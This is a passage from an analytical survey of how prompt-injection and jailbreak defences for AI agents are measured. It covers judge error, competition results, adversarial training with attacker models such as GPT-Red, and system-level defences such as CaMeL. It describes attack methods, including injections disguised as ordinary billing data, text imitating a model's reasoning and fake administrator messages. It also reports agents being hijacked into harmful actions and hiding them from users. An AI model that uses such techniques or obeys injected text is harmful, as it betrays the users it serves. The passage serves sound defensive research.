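*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares both kinds of judge with the majority vote of human raters on 596 replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that most raters also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged more replies than the raters did. Three chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

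Differences between judges can change the measured attack success rate (ASR) more than the defence does. Suppose that 300 out of 600 replies are harmful, and that each judge's precision and recall stay the same. The classifier would flag about 350 replies, for an ASR of 58%. The chat model with the lowest recall would flag about 20, for an ASR of 3%.

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags (the same as recall), and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The measured rate will on average be

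E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if TPR and FPR were 0.76 and 0.16 on one system, but 0.90 and 0.30 on the other. Among real models, Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

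False positives matter most when a defence is good. If the true rate is 1%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% will report nearly 6%, and most of the "successes" will be mistakes. A tester can correct for this by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

But this works only if people have checked the judge on a sample of replies from the same system under the same attack.

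Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this effect with Best-of-N, a jailbreak that tries many random variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks before a correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

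An attacker can also fool the judge on purpose. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that optimised text can greatly inflate a judge's scores, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

### Single messages and conversations

Many jailbreak tests send one message and score one reply, but a real user can keep talking. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 commercial models. They sent each model 2,006 single messages, and separately made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or split a task into parts. SC Media, a security news site, called these attacks prompt injections, but most are better called jailbreaks because the attacker is the user.

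The ASR for single messages ranged from 2% to 65%, and the ASR for attacks in conversation ranged from 8% to 88%. The models also came out in a different order:

| Model | ASR, single message | ASR, conversation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning | 24% | 43% | +19 |
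| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% | −34 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 |

The three Nova models were the only ones that did better in conversation than against single messages. This is more likely because the two tests used different attacks than because longer conversations protected the models. Cisco's researchers had deliberately included single messages with high success rates, and some of these may have suited Nova's weaknesses. An attacker who is allowed several messages can always stop after one, so with the same requests, the best attacker in a conversation should do at least as well as the best attacker with a single message.

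Gemini's rise from 18% to 73% in Cisco's tests could come from the conversation, from different requests or from having more tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn attack may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. *MultiBreak* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by testing single-message and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals, and the multi-turn attacks still exposed more weaknesses. Conversation therefore probably helps attackers, but Cisco's figures don't show by how much.

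Grok's two modes are easier to compare because they were given the same tests. The multi-turn attack success rate was 88% with reasoning off and 43% with it on. A company that tests Grok in one mode and deploys it in the other could badly misjudge its safety.

Small differences in the conversation test mean little. Each model faced about 466 attacks. If the attacks were independent, GPT-5.4's 25% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But there were nearly five attacks per conversation, and if those always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be closer to nine points. The test also left out the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have, and Conley and Chang didn't recheck the success labels. According to SC Media, Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model, which may be right, but Cisco has a commercial interest in that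 conclusion because it sells such protection.

### What a defence adds to a model

A defence should get credit only for the difference between the defended and undefended system under equally strong attacks. *AutoDojo*, by Ma and colleagues, allows this comparison for five models and ten defences: two that add instructions to the prompt (a reminder and Spotlighting), four filters and four system-level defences.

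For each combination of an attacker's goal and a place to plant the text, the program starts from existing attacks and counts how many different user requests each one hijacks. In each of the six rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the counts to generate a possible explanation of why some texts worked better than others, then writes a new one. After the last round, the program returns the best text it has written. The 389 cases came from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. Ma and colleagues left out the office suite because the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

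These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The utility figures come from runs with no attack present.

| Defence | Type | ASR, AgentDojo's own attack | ASR, rewritten attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
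| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

In some rows the rewritten attacks did worse than the old one. Ma and colleagues required the program to return new text even when one of its starting texts worked better. A real attacker would have no such rule, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate, though it may still be too low.

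Even against the rewritten attacks, PIGuard's 28.0% attack success rate is about half of what an attacker could achieve without the filter. But with the filter, GPT-4o-mini completed a third fewer ordinary tasks. The reduction in successful attacks is real, and a reader who noticed only that PIGuard had been "broken" would miss it, but the static result alone would make the filter look like a complete success.

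The same filter added much less protection to Claude Haiku 4.5, where AgentDojo's own attack had a 0.3% success rate even with no defence. The rewritten attacks succeeded in seven cases without PIGuard and three with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the share of ordinary tasks that Haiku completed fell from 70.2% to 47.4%. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, PIGuard cut the higher of the two success rates from 22.6% to 10.5%, and utility from 89.5% to 45.6%. On GPT-5.4-mini, it cut the higher success rate from 8.7% to 5.1%, and utility from 77.2% to 47.4%.

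The system-level defences mostly did better, though CaMeL's perfect score on GPT-4o-mini came with the largest loss of utility. In the table, Progent and ROPE seem to offer a better trade-off between security and utility. But on AgentDyn, where tasks are more open-ended, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with Progent and to 43.3% with ROPE. Ma and three of the other researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

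Doubling the small budget of six rounds raised the ASR against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%. When Ma and colleagues gave the writing model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the ASR fell to 23.4%, because the model focused on getting past the filter and its texts became less persuasive to the agent. By the sanity checks from image research, this drop suggests that the search used the extra information badly and that a better search might beat 28.0%.

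Ma and colleagues ran the evaluation once and report no margins of error, so they draw conclusions only from large gaps, such as PIGuard's.

### How much the user leaves open

The overall rates also hide large differences between user requests. Ma and colleagues sorted the requests by how much they left to the content the agent would read. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user types out. A request to pay the bill in a certain file gives the action but leaves the amount and recipient to the file. The vaguest requests, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, leave even the action open.

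| Request, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent | No defence, AgentDojo's own attack | PIGuard, rewritten attacks | ProtectAI, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and details given | 43.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% |
| Action given, some details left open | 63.9% | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| Action left open | 87.5% | 54.2% | 45.8% |

In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that an attacker had altered. PIGuard removed AgentDojo's own attack from the bill because it was written as a command. The rewritten attack contained no command and looked like ordinary billing information, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. Malicious text doesn't have to look like an instruction, because false data can be enough to mislead an agent when the user has asked it to act on a document's contents.

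Progent, DRIFT and ROPE showed no such pattern on GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the ASR stayed at 11% or less for every kind of request. These defences limit the agent's actions or check where the details came from, so it matters less whether the attacker's text looks like a command.

The figures for the vaguest requests come from only four user tasks, three of them in the Slack environment, so some of the difference may be due to Slack. The pattern also appeared in two of AgentDyn's three environments, but not in the one for everyday errands.

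The average therefore depends on how many vague requests the test includes. In the set behind PIGuard's 28.0%, the vaguest requests made up only 6% of cases. If the three kinds had been equally common, the same results would have averaged 34%. A company whose customers mostly tell Marvin to "deal with my inbox" should expect worse than the published figure.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

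Filters can also lose utility because attacks are so rare. Suppose that one document in 100,000 contains an injection, and that a filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. Out of 100,000 documents, it will almost certainly catch the one injection, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,999 clean ones. If b is the share of documents with an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

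P(injection | alarm) = d · b / [d · b + f · (1 − b)].

Here about 0.1% of the alarms are real. Anyone who had to review the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker has targeted the company and one document in 100 contains an injection, half of the alarms from the same filter will be real. A vendor's test set may be half attacks and half clean text. On that set, 99% of the alarms would be correct, but the buyer could infer very little from that figure about an ordinary inbox.

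Many filters remove suspicious text automatically, so nobody has to review the alarms, but the errors then damage the agent's work. If Marvin reads 20 clean documents for one task, and the filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Ma and colleagues ran PIGuard, ProtectAI and PromptGuard on each sentence separately, which gives a filter many more chances to make a mistake. This may partly explain why PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced utility so much.

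Vendors and researchers sometimes summarise a filter's performance with AUC, the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean text. Jia and colleagues argue that AUC isn't enough, because a filter in use needs a threshold above which it blocks text. In their test, an early version of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 and missed none of the attacks, but at its threshold it also flagged 89% of the clean texts. Attention Tracker, a detector based on a model's internal attention patterns, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on a set of multiple-choice questions but still missed 69% of the attacks.

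### Measuring protection and usefulness together

Jia and colleagues want every evaluation to report both how well a defence stops attacks and how well the system works with the defence in place, because it is easy to make either number look good on its own.

They applied this to StruQ and SecAlign, whose designers had shown only that the defended and undefended models did about equally well against an older OpenAI model. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with undefended Llama 3 8B instead. A judge model preferred StruQ's answers in only 21.6% of cases and SecAlign's in 36.4%, when equally good models would score about 50%. Scores on tasks with known answers fell as well:

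| Model | Utility, seven language tasks | Utility, multiple-choice questions | Success of adaptive GCG, language tasks | Success of adaptive GCG, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The attack figures come from only 50 language cases and 25 multiple-choice ones, so they are rough. Even so, StruQ appears to have lost utility without gaining protection against the strongest attack.

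A defence can lower an attack's success rate by making the model less capable. Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model did the attacker's task correctly, and a less capable model gets more of those tasks wrong. With a simpler, handwritten attack, success on the language tasks fell from 0.52 on undefended Llama to 0.06 with SecAlign. If SecAlign had only made the model worse at every task in proportion to its loss of utility, the success rate would still have been about 0.38. Most of the fall must therefore come from real resistance to that attack, but working this out requires utility scores as well as attack scores.

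OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy had the opposite problem. GPT-4o mini, which uses it, kept good utility, scoring 0.71 on the language tasks and 0.73 on the multiple-choice questions. But the handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the same two sets, so the model did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's.

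## Whether training against attacks makes a model robust

GPT-4o mini is an old model, so its failure is weak evidence about newer ones. Developers now train models against much stronger attacks than the handwritten one that beat it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a public competition in late 2025. By that autumn, Google's newest models and some of Anthropic's were also close to a perfect score on attacks from the same competition. These results are evidence against the view that every defence will fail.

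### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, organised it. Each scenario placed an agent partway through a task, such as sorting a user's email, and let the participant write one passage that the agent would read next. The participant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceal it from the user in its final reply.

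Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed, so they had more information than a stranger writing to Marvin. Several developers sponsored the contest and employ some of the researchers, but the platform hid the models' names from participants.

About 3% of the attack attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability doesn't seem to explain the range. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between ability and robustness that could easily be due to chance, and they think the developer's training methods matter more. These results support the case for training, but they don't show which part of it helped.

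Even Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate means about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, across 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes against every model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants were not running out of ideas when the contest ended.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. As in Hofer and colleagues' tests, attacks collected from a weak model were a poor test of a strong one.

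### Fixed collections and learning attackers

In the simplest form of adversarial training, the developer writes or gathers a fixed set of attacks and trains the model to resist them, as Meta-SecAlign's designers did with handwritten and templated injections. Google DeepMind used this approach with Gemini in 2025. The team fine-tuned the model on a large dataset of injections from an automated attacker, according to a statement quoted by SecurityBrief US. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presented Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family so far, but a few months later Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition.

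The alternative is to let the attacker keep learning while the model trains. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed this idea for image classifiers as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, δ for a change to the image x, S for the set of permitted changes, and L for the loss on the correct label y. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the permitted change that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Training alternates between the two, so the attacker searches again after each adjustment. The classifier that kept 47% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks was trained this way. With a fixed collection of attacks, the attacker searches at most once, against weights that the training then changes.

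Image researchers could define the permitted changes to an image exactly, as a small set, and gradients guided the search through it well. Nobody can define the set of everything a stranger might put in an email, and gradients work poorly on text. Developers of language models therefore have to approximate the inner search with another language model, and the training can cover only the attacks that this model finds.

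### When a larger collection gives a weaker defence

The quality of a collection of attacks may matter more than its size. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack programs that learn from rewards for successful injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith, the program that had made almost no progress against RAISED. The researchers ran both against two small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked.

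They trained the models on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to do what it would have done without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The researchers then attacked each trained model on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three methods not used in training. The table's last two columns give the number of tasks that the most successful of the three methods hijacked.

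| Model and training | Attacks from RL-Hammer | Attacks from PISmith | Hijacked tasks (of 40) after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked tasks (of 40) after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 | 8 |

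PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the gaps were only eight, one and two tasks. If the results are treated as independent samples, even the gap of eight is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size.

He and his colleagues built a third collection with their own program, PIPETTE. It was the largest of the three, and the models trained on it did best in every set-up, with one to eight hijacked tasks. So training on more attacks isn't harmful in itself. But a developer who reports training on thousands of successful attacks hasn't shown how much the model learned from them.

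He and his colleagues think that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few tricks in new words. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's designers found that it could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead uses a language model to describe how each attack diverts the agent, and gives an extra reward for methods that its collection doesn't yet cover. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they haven't compared the model's novelty scores with human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

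Training can also make an agent less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%, and this loss of ability may itself have stopped some attacks. With PIPETTE's full method, Llama completed 41.2%. That method trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and it adds feedback on individual tokens to the score for the whole task.

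The fully trained models did well against attackers that could revise their text about 250 times per task. The stronger of two such attackers hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before the training and 10% after it. The researchers had picked these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the figures don't estimate an average rate. The attacks were also only weakly adaptive, because a model with four billion parameters wrote them, following public instructions that didn't mention PIPETTE.

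### How GPT-Red trains

PIPETTE collects attacks once and then trains on them, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after that training. OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacker model that keeps learning while its targets do. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) built it from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

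In the threat model, the attacker can change one tool response, or a few files that carry no special authority. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text that it will replace. It can try attacks on the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens as well. The training repeats this loop:

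1. The program picks a task, such as research on the web, and one of many defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the threat model, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
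5. The defender reads the final attack and carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In a smaller experiment, the attacker repeatedly found new methods that raised its success rate, which dropped again when the defender learned to resist them. Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against attackers that didn't learn. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust against attacks not used in training. This is good evidence for letting the attacker learn, though the comparison covered only direct prompt injection.

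In early runs with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of methods, much as RL-Hammer and PISmith had. The researchers added more defenders with different weaknesses so that the attacker had to study each one. Attacks that an early version developed against one defender often failed against another, which suggests that it had learned to adapt its attacks to each defender.

### GPT-Red against people

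Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers by taking scenarios from the Gray Swan competition and replacing the human attacks with new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could practise on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did best. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never produce. The comparison may also favour GPT-Red, because GPT-Red practised on GPT-5.1, while human participants may have aimed some attacks at other models.

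GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack exploited the assumption that a message labelled as coming from an administrator is genuine.

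One of its strongest methods was to write text in the style of the defender's reasoning. This works because models can have trouble distinguishing their own reasoning from text in a tool result, a weakness that Ye and colleagues had measured with their classifier.

### What GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of the attacker on its models since GPT-5.2. The tests of GPT-5.6 differed in who wrote the attacks and when:

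| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of competition attacks | People, before GPT-5.6 existed | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| New attacks on competition scenarios | GPT-Red, practising on GPT-5.6 | ASR below 4%, averaged over attempts |
| Attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | Mostly GPT-Red's stronger attacks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
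| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | An attacker trained to specialise in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The perfect score comes from a static attack set. It shows that GPT-5.6 resists attacks that worked on older models, which is useful because real attackers reuse old attack text. But nobody in that test was trying to beat GPT-5.6.

The result below 4% is more impressive because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to the model. In the same test, the rate fell steadily with each successive OpenAI model. However, GPT-Red also supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks, so even though the test scenarios were new to the model, an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

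The lowest scores came from attacks that OpenAI had kept out of the training because they were especially strong. These scores don't measure how often an ordinary attack would succeed, and Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors stop any model from reaching 100% on some tests. The scores still show that training on GPT-Red's weaker attacks didn't fully protect GPT-5.6 from its strongest ones. GPT-Red also had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so most of this evidence is about prompt injection in text.

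### Sixteen agents against one model

Google has its own evidence of progress against the competition's attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, and reports that fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from the competition work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In Dziemian and colleagues' replay, 45% of the attacks had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The sets of attacks may not be identical, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

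Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. They created 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. The attacker controls part of the last tool result the agent reads. An attack counts as successful only if the agent uses the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

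The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents working in eight pairs. Each agent can test 20 attacks, so the group can test at most 320 per scenario. The agents share notes, see one another's best attacks, and start with strategies that worked on an older Gemini model. An attack that triggers the right tool with the wrong details earns a partial score, which guides the search.

The table gives the share of the 100 scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt. The attacking agents couldn't see its reasoning.

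| Defender | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon also resisted all 100 scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash ran the attack. A tester with only these weaker models could have concluded that Argon was immune. Even the perfect score depended on hiding Argon's reasoning from the attacker. When the 3.8 Flash attacker could read that reasoning, Argon resisted only 92% of the scenarios.

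When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 tries and another 21 in the next 170. It was still finding new attacks when the search stopped, so more tries would probably have broken more scenarios. With only 100 scenarios, the 66% left unbroken has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

The attacker may also have been weaker than it could be, because its list of strategies stayed fixed in the main tests. In a separate test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon started with an empty list and added whatever worked in each scenario. The share of scenarios in which 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 tries fell to 5%, from 34% with the fixed list. Argon's own 87% might also fall if its attacker could learn this way.

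But the table also shows that some models are much harder to attack than others. The same attackers that broke 99 scenarios on Kimi K3 broke only 34 on Argon, although their starting strategies came from attacks on a Gemini model. Saying that all models are "vulnerable to prompt injection" leaves out this difference.

### Do harmless goals measure security?

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose injection goals that would do little damage, such as recording an unwanted heart rate, because they wanted to measure only how well a model sticks to its user's instructions. A model that is bad at this might record the heart rate but still refuse to send a password to a stranger, because it recognises the harm.

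They also argue that attackers can cause harm by combining steps that are harmless on their own. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

Their argument is strongest when an action is harmful only because of its context. In one of the competition's scenarios, the attacker had to make an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read. Agents routinely do this, so a model that looks for dangerous requests would have little to notice. The argument is weaker for goals such as sending out a secret key, where recognising the harm is itself a useful defence. Argon's 66% therefore probably underestimates its resistance to openly harmful goals. Repeating the test with such goals and the same attacker and budget would show by how much.

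Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. This was a sensible way to measure the models themselves, but customers normally use the models with those defences on.

In a smaller test, the outer defences stayed on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six of them within 25 tries. That is far fewer than in the main test, where 3.6 Flash resisted almost no attacks. The attacker, the goals and the budget also changed, so the defences may explain only part of the difference. Some attacks still succeeded, even though the attacker had few tries.

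### Robust against whom, and for how long

Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in none, 13 or 34 of the same 100 scenarios, depending on the attacker and the budget, and none of these figures is the model's true robustness. The highest figure means that Argon, without outside defences and with its reasoning hidden, resisted 66 of 100 injections with harmless goals when a group of Argon agents had 320 tries at each. That result is too narrow to support either a developer's claim that "Argon resists prompt injection" or a sceptic's claim that "Argon is broken".

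Such a claim also goes out of date. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios when its own generation attacked it, but in 34% when Argon did, with the same number of tries and no change to its weights. A company that chose 3.8 Flash because of the first figure would have had to test it again when Argon came out. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, likewise warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that no one can solve this problem once and for all.

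Defenders could still gain ground if each new model is better than the last at resisting attackers as capable as itself. Kurakin and colleagues' results allow a rough check. When each Gemini model attacked itself with 150 tries, 3.6 Flash resisted attack in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. Most of the gain came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and four models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but attackers didn't pull ahead over this period. Wallace and colleagues hope for a similar pattern at OpenAI, where each more robust model would help train a stronger attacker, which would help train the next model.

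Even 87% would be a poor result for an assistant like Marvin if the attacker wanted to forward private mail and needed only one success. Dziemian et al. and Kurakin et al. both advise developers not to rely on training alone. Dziemian et al. recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take.

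## Defences that restrict the system instead of relying on the model

Many critics of filters and training prefer system-level defences, such as taking away Marvin's tool for sending mail. They assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and they want to limit what can happen next. Willison quotes a strict version from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

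Removing tools achieves this, but an owner who wants help with email needs Marvin to both read and send it. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent let an agent keep both abilities, but they use ordinary code to control how it combines them.

### One email task in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on a pattern Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In that pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

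Suppose Marvin runs on CaMeL, and its owner asks it to send the March budget to the accountant, whose address is in Bob's latest email. That email also quotes a stranger's message, which contains hidden instructions.

1. The privileged model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches Bob's email, asks the quarantined model for the accountant's address, fetches the budget and sends it to that address.
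2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, starts to run the program. It stores Bob's email in a variable and attaches labels saying where the text came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email. If the stranger's text asks for the whole inbox to be deleted, nothing happens, because this model has no tools and the program has no line that deletes anything. But the text may get the model to return the stranger's address instead of the accountant's.
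4. The interpreter stores that address and copies the email's labels to it, so the address still counts as untrusted.
5. The interpreter fetches the budget. Its label names the owner and two colleagues as permitted readers.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule for the email tool. A reasonable rule would allow the message if the owner typed the address or if the recipient may already read the budget. The stranger's address fails on both counts, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the owner.

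Writing the program in advance stops the stranger from adding actions. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the program may take the details of its planned actions from text that the stranger controls. CaMeL therefore also needs the labels and the rule.

The rule would also block the accountant's real address unless she was already a permitted reader. The interpreter records where an address came from but not whose address Bob meant to give, so the owner has to decide.

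### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks labels, but its main model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable if showing it to the main model would make the conversation untrusted. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.

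Each label says whether the data is trusted and who may read it. If FIDES combines items x and y, the result is untrusted if either item is, and

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES can then require that consequential actions come from a trusted context and that data go only to its permitted readers.

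Some tasks depend on what an email says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if somebody has asked for one. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and answer yes or no, then show the main model only that answer, which is too short to carry an instruction. But an attacker can still cause a false "yes" and may then supply false details for the meeting.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

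A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. A solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies a policy change automatically if the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Other changes need approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, because the set of allowed tool calls can't grow without approval. Progent doesn't track where data came from, so a rule that allows any message to Alice will also allow a message containing a stranger's text.

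### What the guarantees depend on

CaMeL and FIDES guarantee, roughly, that untrusted text can't make the agent take an action that the rules forbid, given the labels on the data. Progent guarantees that untrusted text can't add to the allowed calls without approval. These guarantees cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no test can do, but they depend on several conditions.

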